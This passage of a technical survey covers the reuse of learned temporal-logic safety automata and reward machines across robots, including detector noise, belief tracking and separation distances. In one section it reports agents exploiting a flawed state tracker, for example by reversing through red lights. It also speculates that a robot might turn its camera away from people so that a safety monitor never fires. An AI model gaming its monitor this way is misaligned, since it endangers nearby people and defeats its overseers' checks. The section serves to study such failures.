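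In a simulated driving task, the conformal threshold raised the share of true cases detected from 83% to 93%, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues' method recognised the phases of a task with an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model that they queried in words. The robot-arm result supports the reply, though it covers only five episodes and a comparison with a small model.

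Examples helped much less when Rudas and Kuzmenko used 200 labelled images to retrain parts of their models. The overall scores changed by less than 0.03. They suspect that 50 images per danger level were too few. Another likely reason is that retraining adjusts many weights, while Kapoor and colleagues only had to fit one number per symbol.

The conformal guarantee doesn't automatically transfer to the second kitchen, because images from a new camera in a new room don't come from the same distribution as the old recordings. Somebody has to label new images. For the symbol *near*, they can do this safely by having people walk past the robot while its knives are in the drawer. They should ask these people whether the robot *would* be too close if it were holding a knife, since most people will accept a spoon at a distance where they would object to a blade.

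## Fourth view: replace fixed symbols with predicates that take parameters or objects

The first three views keep the list of symbols and disagree about how to compute them. The fourth view holds that the list is the problem, because its propositions refer to particular people and objects. Suppose the feedback in the first kitchen led to a rule that uses "near Alice" and "holding the bread knife". If Bob comes to stay or the owner buys a cleaver, the rule doesn't cover them, however good the detectors are.

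A *predicate* is a statement containing a variable. For example, near(x) becomes true or false once x stands for a particular person, and sharp(y) once y stands for a particular tool. A rule can apply the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for at least one") to these variables, so it can cover people and tools that never appeared in training. A variable can also stand for a number, such as d in "somebody is within d metres".

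### The knife rule with quantifiers

Let x stand for any person and y for any object that the robot can pick up. The knife rule becomes

∀x ∀y G((pick(y) ∧ sharp(y)) → (¬near(x) ∧ X(stow(y) R ¬near(x)))).

Here stow(y) R ¬near(x), where R stands for "release", means that the robot must not be near x up to and including the step in which it stows y. If it never stows y, it must stay away from x forever. So once the robot picks up a sharp object, it must stay away from everyone until it has put that object back. For one knife and one person, the formula agrees with the knife table on every trace.

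If every proposition names a particular tool or person, three sharp tools and four people require 12 rules, one written or learned for each tool-person pair, and a fifth person adds three more. The quantified version is a single rule that stays the same no matter who is present.

This saves effort in writing and learning the rule, but not in running it. A monitor still has to track which of the three tools are out, which takes 2³ = 8 states plus the violation state. With six tools, it needs 2⁶ + 1 = 65 states.

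The original symbol near already means that *some person*, not Alice in particular, is close by, so the quantifier over people is inside the detector. Writing near(x) therefore gains nothing as long as the rule treats everyone alike. A parameter does help with tools. Suppose the robot takes out two knives and puts one of them away. The original automaton reads {pick}, {pick}, {stow} and returns to q0, so it raises no alarm when the robot then approaches somebody with the other knife. The quantified rule detects this violation because y links each stow to the pick of the same knife.

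### Reward machines with quantified transitions

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, developed *first-order reward machines*, whose transitions carry formulas with predicates and quantifiers. Their test environment is a grid with a goal cell and numbered checkpoints of several colours. For the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", the machine has three transitions in a row:

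- from u0 to u1 if ∀X.yellow(X)
- from u1 to u2 if ∃X.blue(X)
- from u2 to the accepting state if goal

The condition ∃X.blue(X) holds if the current label contains a blue checkpoint. An agent can't stand on every yellow checkpoint at once, so the machine evaluates ∀X.yellow(X) over a *buffer* of all labels since it entered its current state. The condition holds once every yellow checkpoint has appeared in the buffer, in any order.

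A propositional machine has to name each checkpoint, so it needs a separate state for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited. That makes 4 states for two checkpoints and 64 for six, while the first-order machine needs only u0 and u1. The buffer records the visited checkpoints instead, and the agent receives one extra bit of input per yellow checkpoint.

This language is too weak to express the quantified knife rule. Each quantifier covers only one predicate, and a variable can't carry over from one transition to the next, so the machine can't combine pick and sharp into "the robot picks up something sharp", or require the robot to stow the same knife it picked up. An engineer could get around this by defining a single predicate bare(Y), meaning "the sharp tool Y is out of its holder", and treating ∃Y.bare(Y) ∧ ∃X.near(X) as a violation. But then the detector for bare has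 to keep track of the tools.

The buffer can also make a safety rule wrong. If away(X) means that person X is at a safe distance, ∀X.away(X) becomes true when Alice is away in one step and Bob in the next, even if at each step the other was close. The condition ¬∃X.near(X) avoids this, since ∃ depends only on the current label.

To learn a machine, the agent explores, and the simulator marks each run as complete or incomplete. A logic solver then searches for the machine with the fewest rules that accepts every complete run and no incomplete one. Whenever a new run contradicts the current machine, the solver searches again. The table shows how long the final search took.

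| Task | First-order machine | Propositional machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 1.0 s | 16.3 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, never touching lava | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | 12.8 s | no result within an hour |

The large savings come from ∀, which replaces many states, whereas ∃ only replaces parallel transitions between the same two states. The lava task has no ∀, so both machines have the same number of states and took about the same time to learn. The knife rule over bare and near has no ∀ either, so a learner would probably save little time on it.

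The preference for few rules also affects when the learner generalises. If Alice is the only person in the first kitchen, near(Alice) and ∃X.near(X) fit the same runs and are equally short. Once Bob also appears, naming both people takes two transitions, so the learner chooses the quantified version, which needs only one. It adds an exception, like the one for checkpoint 12, only after a run shows that the exception is needed.

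Ardon and colleagues tested transfer with a machine for the task "all yellow checkpoints, then the goal". They learned the machine on grids with two yellow checkpoints and reused it on grids with four and six. The first-order machine needed no change, whereas a propositional machine with symbols for only the original two checkpoints would have rewarded the agent too early. Each state of the machine has its own policy. The researchers kept the policy for walking to the goal and retrained the one for visiting the yellow checkpoints, and the agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch. When the researchers instead retrained every policy, starting from the old ones, the gain with six checkpoints was marginal. An agent with one policy for the whole machine failed in the new grids.

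### Propositions with numerical parameters

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates that take numbers as parameters. For its robot arm, pos(x, y, z) is true when the gripper is within 7 centimetres of the point (x, y, z). Each predicate f has one labelling function L_f(s, x_f), which takes the state s and the parameters x_f and returns 0 or 1. The knife robot could use near(d), meaning "somebody is within d metres". The distance would then be part of the rule, where an engineer could read it and change it for a robot with a longer arm.

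The method trains one agent to follow many temporal-logic formulas. Such agents usually learn a separate list of numbers, an *embedding*, for every proposition. This becomes impractical with continuous parameters, since dividing each of three coordinates into 11 intervals gives 1,331 propositions. Cloete and colleagues instead train a small neural network per predicate to compute the embedding from the parameters. The agent can then aim for a position that was never a target during training.

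In the harder environments, an agent almost never completes a task by chance, so the method also rewards it for getting closer to the next subgoal. The designer supplies a rough measure of closeness for each predicate, such as the distance from the gripper to the nearest cube of the right colour. The extra reward at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score based on these measures, s and s′ are the current and next states, and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, these terms cancel out except for the starting value of Φ, which the agent can't influence, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

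The table gives the range of success rates for tasks that an agent can finish, excluding those that go on forever.

| Simulated environment | Predicates | Embedding only | With closeness rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot among coloured zones | at(colour) | 94.9–99.7% | little or no benefit |
| 21×21 grid with radiation | loc(x, y), rad(threshold) | 85.5–99.9% | little or no benefit |
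| Two drones | pos(x, y, z) | still improving when training ended | 84.4–96.2% |
| Robot arm with three coloured cubes | pos(x, y, z), rot(angles), has(colour) | near zero | 75.7–97.1% |

Parameterised embeddings were enough on their own in the two easier environments, where they generally did much better than dividing the parameters into intervals or adding them to the agent's observations. In the arm environment, they achieved almost nothing without the closeness rewards. To bring a cube of a given colour to a given position and orientation, the arm first has to grasp the right cube, which it almost never does by chance.

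The formulas contain no quantifiers, and every parameter has a fixed value within a formula. Cloete and colleagues explain that the formulas therefore reduce to ordinary temporal logic, whereas no general procedure can turn every quantified temporal formula into a finite automaton. In a kitchen with a complete list of tools and people, a program can still expand the quantified knife rule into its 12 cases, but it would have to repeat the expansion whenever a guest arrives.

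An earlier experiment tested an agent on propositions that were entirely new to it. In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues trained an agent on a 7×7 grid where it had to reach some letters and avoid others. They gave each letter a random list of three numbers and used the same list in the grid and in the formula. After training with 12 letters, the agent averaged a return of 0.667 when half the letters were new and 0.607 when all of them were, compared with −0.374 for random moves. (A completed task earns 1 and a violation −1.)

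The agent could succeed by matching the numbers in the formula with the numbers in the grid, whatever the letter was. A household robot can't do the same, because the word "cleaver" in a rule and the pixels of a cleaver have nothing obvious in common. Vaezipoor and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It also doesn't include a score for the same agent on familiar letters only, so it is unclear how much new letters lower the agent's performance.

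### Formulas over the raw state

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) drops the separate labelling function. Each transition has a *guard*, an arithmetic formula over the variables that the environment reports. In the paper's office environment, the robot observes only its coordinates, so the guard for entering an office might be 5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6. In each state, guards that lead to different next states must not hold for the same observation, and at least one guard must hold for every possible observation.

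They criticise other reward machines, including first-order ones, for relying on someone to write a labelling function for each environment. If a task depends on whether x lies in some interval, that person must already know the interval. Krug and Neider's program can find it from rewards:

1. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with the real ones as the agent practises.
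2. When they differ, it saves the run as a counterexample.
3. A solver searches for the smallest machine, including the limits of its intervals, that gives the right rewards on all saved runs.

The user supplies a template (here, one interval per variable) and the number of formulas available in each state. One task was to visit two offices in order and return to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. On a grid, the program found a machine that gives the right rewards on every run that can occur, and the agent learned an optimal policy. With continuous coordinates, the limits for the first office were off by at most about 0.002 on a floor 15 units wide, and the policy was good but not optimal.

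Krug and Neider used each machine only in the environment where they had learned it. Reusing one elsewhere would require the new robot to report the same variables, in the same units and from the same origin, because a guard on x is useless if the robot reports only joint angles. The values would also have to refer to the same things in both environments. If the office is now at x = 8, the original guard rewards a visit to the wrong room.

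Irrelevant variables can also cause trouble, since the template sets an interval for each one. Suppose the robot also reports the temperature, which stayed between 18 and 24 °C during training. The data then don't determine whether the interval should include 15 °C, and in a colder building the guard might never hold.

A guard on the distance to the nearest person would transfer more easily than a guard on coordinates. But as with detectors written as code, something else on the robot has to measure that distance first, because intervals for individual pixels would hardly be enough to recognise a person.

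Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, make it easier to change the numbers. Their formulas can combine several kinds of data, as in this condition for a warehouse robot:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

The formula requires the robot to be within a distance r of the point (x₀, y₀), with the object "H123" and a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks the condition, so nobody has to write separate code for it. If the object moves to another shelf, an engineer changes only x₀ and y₀. The robot must still report its position, the object's identity and its weight. The full logic also allows quantifiers and comparisons between a variable's current and next values. These can make formulas undecidable, so Olivieri and colleagues use a more restricted part of the logic.

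### Transferring a rule and transferring a policy

These experiments give evidence about different kinds of reuse. A policy transfers if the agent can still act well in a new task, and a rule transfers if its verdicts are still correct.

| Work | Where the rule came from | What worked in new tasks without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ardon and colleagues | learned from complete and incomplete runs | the machine and the policy for reaching the goal |
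| Cloete and colleagues | supplied by the researchers | the policy, with new formulas and parameter values |
| Krug and Neider | learned from rewards | no transfer test |
| Vaezipoor and colleagues | supplied by the researchers | the policy, with new letters |

A monitor needs only the rule, so the failure of the single policy in Ardon and colleagues' larger grids would not count against reusing a safety automaton. The high success rates in *PlatoLTL* aren't evidence for reuse either. They show that an agent can follow a new instruction, but the researchers wrote the instructions and used the simulator to check whether the agent had followed them.

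Ardon and colleagues applied a learned rule to new objects. It gave the right verdicts because they had defined the new task, like the original, as visiting all yellow checkpoints. Nobody can guarantee that the same household rule will be right for new objects. For instance, when butter knives appeared in the second kitchen, the old labels were no longer enough to determine the person's verdict.

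### New instances, but not new properties

Every predicate still needs a detector, which can be harder to build than one for a plain proposition. To evaluate near(x), the robot must find each person separately. To match stow(y) with the right pick(y), it must recognise the same knife, even if there are two identical ones in the drawer. A quantifier also covers only the people and objects that the software has found. Real robots would need uncertain and learned labelling functions, which Cloete and colleagues leave to future work.

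With a good detector for sharp, the quantified rule covers a cleaver that the robot has never seen before. It doesn't cover a pan of hot oil, because the pan isn't sharp and the rule mentions no other dangerous property. *PlatoLTL* has the same limit as an explicit assumption: every proposition in every task must be an instance of a predicate from a shared set that the designer knows in advance. (Inventing a new predicate such as hot(y) is a separate problem.)

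An engineer could choose a broader predicate from the start, such as dangerous(y), which would cover both the cleaver and the oil. But the detector would then have to identify dangerous objects, and what counts as dangerous is part of what the person's feedback was supposed to teach. Training an agent to act on such a predicate would also be harder. Cloete and colleagues warn that a useful measure of closeness may be difficult to write for a complex predicate, because the predicate combines in one symbol what a more detailed formula would spell out.

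## How much detector error a reused automaton can tolerate

All four views lead to detectors that are sometimes wrong. How much an error matters depends on which proposition is wrong and when, because the automaton's memory can preserve the effect of a single mistake for a long time.

### How long one wrong label matters

Suppose the pick detector misses the robot taking out a knife. The automaton stays in q0, where the label near has no effect, so even a perfect near detector can't help. The automaton monitors nothing until the robot puts the knife back. If the robot takes out a knife 20 times a day and the detector misses 2% of picks, this happens every two or three days on average.

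| Error | Effect | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| missed pick | automaton in q0 with a knife out, so it ignores people | when the robot puts the knife away |
| false stow | the same | the same |
| missed stow | automaton in q1 with no knife out, so the next approach counts as a violation | when the robot next takes out a knife, if nobody has come near by then |
| false pick | the same | the same |
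| missed near, knife out | one dangerous step goes unreported | at the next step |
| false near, knife out | automaton in the violation state | never |

The automaton is fairly tolerant of missed near labels. If the detector misses 10% of them independently and a person stays close for five steps, it misses all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. False near labels are a bigger problem because the automaton can't leave the violation state. If the detector wrongly reports a person nearby in 1% of steps, again independently, the probability of a false violation over 500 steps with the knife out is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. To keep this below 5%, the detector could make only about one false report in 10,000 steps.

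Requiring three near labels in a row lowers the probability of a false violation to about 0.05%, but the automaton then misses about 12.5% of the five-step approaches and every approach that lasts only one or two steps. The fix also relies on the detector's errors being independent, and a detector that mistakes a coat on a chair for a person will probably do so three times in a row.

The effect of detector error also depends on the choice of propositions. With the proposition hold, the software checks at every step whether the robot has a knife in its hand, so a wrong answer at one step doesn't affect the next. A detector that misses 2% of hold labels leaves 2% of the steps with a knife in hand unmonitored, whereas one that misses 2% of picks leaves 2% of entire knife episodes unmonitored. An approach that lasts several steps is therefore much more likely to go unnoticed with the second detector.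 But with hold, the chance of a false alarm still grows with every step that people are nearby, since a single false label is enough for a permanent violation.

### Agents trained on correct labels

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents cope with label errors they had not seen in training. They trained ten agents in each of two simulated worlds, using correct labels and handcrafted reward machines, until the agents always succeeded. Then they corrupted the labels. At a noise level of 10%, each label had a 10% chance of losing one proposition or having it replaced by a random one.

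In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, signs in the first room show which symbol the agent must collect and sometimes which room it must collect it in.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
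| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Every failed episode in CookieWorld ran out of time after 500 steps. In SymbolWorld, every failure came from collecting a wrong symbol, or the right symbol in the wrong room, after about as many steps as a successful episode takes. Nodari and Cerutti explain that the machine enters the state for a particular goal when the agent first sees the signs. An error at that moment sends it to the state for another goal, and correct labels afterwards don't return it to the right one. Random noise rarely occurs at that moment, which is partly why the success rate stays high.

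A missed pick has the same structure because the automaton has only one chance to register it. For a safety rule, the SymbolWorld failures are therefore more worrying than the timeouts, even though they are fewer.

### Three ways to track the automaton's state

If software knows that its labels are uncertain, it doesn't have to trust them. Li and colleagues, in the 2024 study that also tried GPT-4o as a detector, compared three ways to track the state of a reward machine:

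1. The software takes the detector's best guess at each label and moves the machine accordingly. Any error carries over to later states.
2. The software keeps a probability for every machine state and updates these probabilities at each step, as if each label error were independent of the others.
3. A neural network reads the whole history of observations and actions and predicts the probability of each machine state directly.

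The independent update is essentially the one Umili and colleagues use to train detectors. It averages over the states that the possible labels would lead to, weighting each by its label's probability.

The independent update can be badly wrong, even though it looks like the careful choice. In Li and colleagues' main example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. If it digs in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3, the probability that it has gold becomes 0.3. If it digs there again, the update gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it gives 1 − 0.7^k, which is about 0.97 for ten digs. The correct probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does, and the robot has learned nothing since the first dig.

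The same thing can happen to the knife robot even if the near detector never gives a false alarm. Suppose the robot works for 500 steps with a knife out, and at each step the detector gives a coat in the corner a 1% chance of being a person. The independent update raises the probability of a violation to 99%, but the correct figure is 1% if the doubt is about the same coat every time.

In the gold mine, the software can avoid counting the same detector error more than once by updating its belief only on the first dig in each cell. This is harder when no two camera images are identical, because the software has to work out which images share an error. An engineer could perhaps track each detected figure and count the uncertainty about it only once.

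### Why a belief in a violation never falls

A better detector doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the robot has a knife out and sees a shape that is equally likely to be a person or a coat, so the probability of a violation should be 0.5. At the next step, the robot sees clearly that the shape is a coat and always was. The probability should now be zero, but the independent update can't lower it because the automaton can't leave the violation state.

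Li and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that the independent update can't always give the right belief in a partially observable environment, whatever probabilities the detector supplies. Trusting each label can't either, because it never represents uncertainty. Predicting from the whole history can give the right belief, at least with an ideal network, because a later observation can change how an earlier one is interpreted. If the agent can observe the full state of its environment, all three methods can be correct.

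The three methods also produced different behaviour when agents learned to act on them. In the traffic-light environment, an agent that enters the intersection in reverse can't see the light. In the kitchen environment, a cleaning robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the robot can't see which are done until it goes in.

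| Environment | Trust each label | Independent update | Predict from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up pyrite at a cell rated 0.6 and goes to the depot | digs in the same cells again and again | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | wanders around outside | goes in and does the chores |

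The agent that reversed through red lights was exploiting its own tracker, whose best guess was always "no violation" because the light was red less than half the time. The cleaning robot had the opposite problem, because its belief that each chore was done rose as 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps that belief was 98%, so the robot had no reason to open the kitchen door.

These agents were maximising a reward, and the flaws in the tracker made it easy to get a false reading that they had earned it. A robot learning to act under a reused safety automaton could do something similar, for instance by turning its camera away from people so that `near` is never the most likely label.

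In a fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods led to good behaviour. The labels were most uncertain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, but the car could reduce that uncertainty by driving closer. On recordings of random driving, however, only the method that predicts from history tracked the machine's state well. An agent that can act to reduce its uncertainty may therefore tolerate a less accurate tracker than a monitor that only observes.

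### The best tracker is the hardest to reuse

Prediction from history performed well everywhere, and its results were close to those of an agent with the true labels. Agents with ordinary recurrent networks, which were given no information about the task's structure, made little progress.

The drawback is that the network predicts the states of one particular machine. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 episodes per environment (103,000 to 3.7 million steps), with the true machine state supplied at every step. They acknowledge this limitation and warn that the network may do badly if some transitions are rare in the data. In a safety automaton, the rare transitions would usually be the ones into the violation state.

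The manufacturer with 5 robot models, 20 rules and 10 propositions could need 100 state predictors under this approach, compared with 50 detectors under the fixed-vocabulary view. To obtain the true state of the knife automaton for every training step, an engineer would also have to do most of the work of labelling pick, stow and near.

For the colour task, the network first predicts the individual propositions and then combines them over time. An engineer could presumably reuse the part that predicts propositions across rules and retrain only the part that combines them, but the experiments didn't test this.

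### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

In these experiments the machine was correct and only the labels were uncertain. An engineer in the second kitchen may also need to relearn the rule, with only the new robot's noisy labels to learn from.

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method for this called Prob-IRM and tested it in grid worlds. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the journal version from October 2026, extends it to continuous environments. The method works as follows:

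1. Each proposition has a sensor with known error rates. The program uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor report into a probability.
2. It converts every recorded run into ten definite traces by drawing each proposition at random, at each step, with its probability. It then removes empty labels and immediate repetitions.
3. A logic solver looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each trace that it gets wrong. Traces that come up often have higher penalties, so the solver can dismiss rare ones as noise.
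4. The agent practises with this machine and tracks its state with the independent update. If its final beliefs disagree too much with the actual outcomes over many episodes, the solver runs again.

The method assumes that the program knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or remained incomplete. The journal version suggests that a human supervisor could provide this information, but the assumption then holds only if the supervisor never makes a mistake.

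Bayes' rule matters because most propositions are rarely true. In a worked example from the journal version, a sensor for coffee machines is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a machine, so a positive report is right only 65% of the time. If the knife robot takes out a knife once in 1,000 steps, only about 9% of the positive reports from an equally accurate pick detector would be right.

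The experiments used "sensor confidences" of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of positive reports are right, not that the sensor has a 20% chance of error at every step. On the map with two coffee machines, a sensor with this confidence makes an error only about once in 213 steps.

### How well Prob-IRM works

The journal version compares Prob-IRM with three alternatives: a correct handcrafted machine, a recurrent network without a machine, and an older learner that treats every label as correct. It tests them on three office tasks on a grid, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and three tasks of touching moving coloured balls in a particular order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first thing the agent needed was noisy, or two sensors when the agent could fetch coffee and mail in either order.

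Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as the handcrafted machine on all six tasks, though it often took longer to reach that level. The one clear exception was visiting four places in order at a confidence of 0.8, where one difficult random seed lowered the results. The recurrent network failed on all the office tasks and on the hardest ball task. The older learner did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

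At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence. Performance began to fall at four places and collapsed at five, because runs without label errors became too rare to learn from. A safety rule that depends on a long sequence of events could have the same problem, though the knife rule depends on only two or three.

When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct, handcrafted one. In the handcrafted machine, a little probability moved into the "finished" state at every step and stayed there, so episodes could end before the agent had done anything. This probability built up more slowly in the learned machine.

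The learned automaton compensated for the errors of particular sensors, which helps the agent but could be wrong for a robot with other sensors. If the knife automaton had learned to ignore brief approaches because the old near detector often gave false reports, it would keep ignoring them even with a better detector. An engineer who wants to reuse a rule would do better to correct for noise outside the automaton.

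The journal version also replaces the artificial noise with trained classifiers. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for decorations. The agent has to avoid the decorations, so the least reliable detector mattered most for safety. Neither the handcrafted nor the learned machine led to optimal behaviour, and the learned one was slightly worse.

### Limits of Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM has the same problem because it treats each step's observation as independent. If the agent stays beside a possible coffee machine for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. The journal version reports little practical effect in its experiments. This is less reassuring for a household robot because it may work next to the same coat for an hour.

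As in the kitchen with the locking door, the learner can also leave out steps that the environment enforces, such as passing the coffee machine when it is on the only route to the office. Detector noise may occasionally help, because a missed coffee label can produce a trace that would otherwise never occur, but this is unreliable.

The solver can alternate forever between two wrong machines. If a task is complete when the agent reaches either A or B, one machine may accept only A and the next only B, because the penalty for adding the missing transition is larger than the penalty for ignoring the traces that need it. Each switch requires exponentially more new traces than the last, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

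### Learning which labels belong to which places

Repeated observations can also make the labels more accurate. In Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues' *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022), the agent keeps a probability that each proposition is true in each cell, such as a 70% chance that a cell contains an obstacle. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading, and treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5. When the probabilities have changed enough, the agent discards its reward machine, policy and saved traces, and starts again with the improved labels.

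If the gold-mining robot could inspect the same cell repeatedly in this way, it would learn whether the cell contains gold, instead of becoming ever more confident that it has already found some. But repeated readings help only if their errors are independent, so they wouldn't correct a detector that makes the same mistake every time it looks at a coat.

Verginis and colleagues also show that a single wrong label can make the correct rule impossible to express. In a ten-cell office, the agent must bring coffee to a desk without touching an obstacle. If the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in one free cell, a permitted route through that cell and a forbidden route through a real obstacle can both produce the trace ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {obstacle}, {office}. No machine can accept one route and reject the other, so relearning won't help until the label improves. Some other errors are harmless, such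 as confusing coffee with water when the task is to fetch either one.

The method tolerated very inaccurate sensors. In one setting, the probability of a positive report was a random number between 0.1 and 0.9, chosen separately for true and false propositions. In another, the sensor was always wrong. The agent still learned the task, because it had the sensor's error rates and could reverse a report that was reliably false. The agent can't use a sensor that is equally likely to report an obstacle whether or not one is there.

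On 75 floor plans of real houses, agents that updated their labels converged in a median of 40,000 to 49,000 steps, depending on the sensor. Without updates, the median was 190,000 steps, even after Verginis and colleagues excluded 12 floor plans on which the search for a machine took too long. On a more complex task, agents without updates never found a machine.

The method also provably finds an optimal policy eventually, but the proof assumes that the labels become correct after a finite time and that episodes are extremely long. For the ten-cell office and a machine with four states, the proof requires episodes of 10,239 steps, and this length roughly doubles with each additional cell.

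The method could help locate a knife block or a stove in the second kitchen if somebody first measured the sensor's error rates. It wouldn't help much with the proposition "near", because people move around. Verginis and colleagues leave propositions that change over time and sensors with unexpected error rates to future work.

### Lost reward and missed violations

The error levels in these studies are hard to compare, because each study defines them in its own way.

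| Study | Label errors | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nodari and Cerutti | one proposition removed or replaced in 1–50% of labels | success rate, steps, type of failure |
| Li and colleagues | errors of trained detectors, at no chosen rate | reward, probability given to the true machine state |
| Verginis and colleagues | random error rates, known to the agent | steps until the agent succeeds |
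| *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* | 80%, 90% or 100% of positive reports correct, plus trained classifiers | reward |

None of the four papers reports how often the automaton missed a violation or registered one that hadn't occurred. Nodari and Cerutti come closest by separating timeouts from wrong goals.

Average reward can't replace these numbers. In the Prob-IRM experiments, a completed task earns 1, a run that ends in failure earns −1, and an incomplete one earns 0. An agent could average 0.6 by succeeding in 60% of runs and running out of time in the rest without breaking the rule, or by succeeding in 80% and breaking the rule in 20%.

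Research on shields measures safety directly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that allows for perception errors. Agents using it were less likely to reach unsafe states than agents using shields that assume perfect perception. The paper defines safety as avoiding a fixed set of states and uses no automaton. An engineer could in principle add the knife automaton by treating each pair of environment state and automaton state as a single state, but the shield would then also have to allow for uncertainty about whether a knife is out.

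*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates a detector's error rates from a limited set of labelled examples and gives each rate a confidence interval. The shield tracks a cautious range of beliefs about the true state and allows an action only if it meets a chosen lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps. The guarantee requires a known model of the environment and true error rates that lie within the intervals. In four case studies, this approach improved safety over earlier methods. The second robot would need new intervals because its detectors make different errors.

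Researchers could measure missed violations with little extra work whenever they have the true labels, as they do in a simulator. They would run the same automaton twice on each trajectory, once on the true labels and once on the detected ones, and count the violations that appear in only one run. On a real robot, they would have to stage the violations. If the automaton catches all of 299 independent staged violations, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind.

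## Whether a symbol marks the same danger on a different robot, and whether raw states do better

A reused automaton can be unsafe even if its detector agrees with the true labels at every step, because the true labels depend on how somebody defined the symbol. Suppose that on the first robot, *near* meant "a person is within 0.58 metres". An engineer could copy that definition to a faster robot and build a detector that applies it perfectly. If the faster robot only starts to brake when *near* becomes true, it may still hit the person.

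### The distance a robot needs to stop

Standards for industrial robots define a distance for this purpose. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest distance at which a robot can still stop before it collides with a person, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

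S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Most of the specification's requirements are now in part 2 of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which has a mandatory annex on separation distance.

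If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant … Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). Two robots might both take 0.1 seconds to react and then brake at a constant rate while a person walks towards them at 1.6 m/s.

| | Slow robot | Fast robot |
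|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Stopping time | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |
| Total before C, Z_d and Z_r | 0.58 m | 1.72 m |

If the fast robot starts to react only when the person is 0.58 metres away, they collide about 0.19 seconds later, with the robot still moving at nearly 1.3 m/s. The opposite mistake, giving a slow robot the 1.72-metre threshold, is safer but makes it stop for people at three times the necessary distance.

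Both robots brake at 2.5 m/s², so they could be the same machine working at two speeds. In that case, a more urgent task would make the old threshold for *near* too small, even with the same hardware. Replacing the detector can have the same effect. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of four kinds of image-recognition software by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay depended on the software, and a longer delay increases the necessary distance. For the fast robot in the table, an extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.31 metres, so a more accurate but slower detector needs a larger threshold.

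An engineer can avoid the stale threshold by defining *near* as "closer than S_p" and remeasuring the reaction and stopping times on each robot. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the specification also allows software to recalculate the distance continuously from the current speeds. For a robot moving at speed v with the brakes and reaction time in the table, the distance in metres is 0.16 + 0.74v + 0.2v². The automaton stays the same, and *near* keeps its meaning even though the threshold changes.

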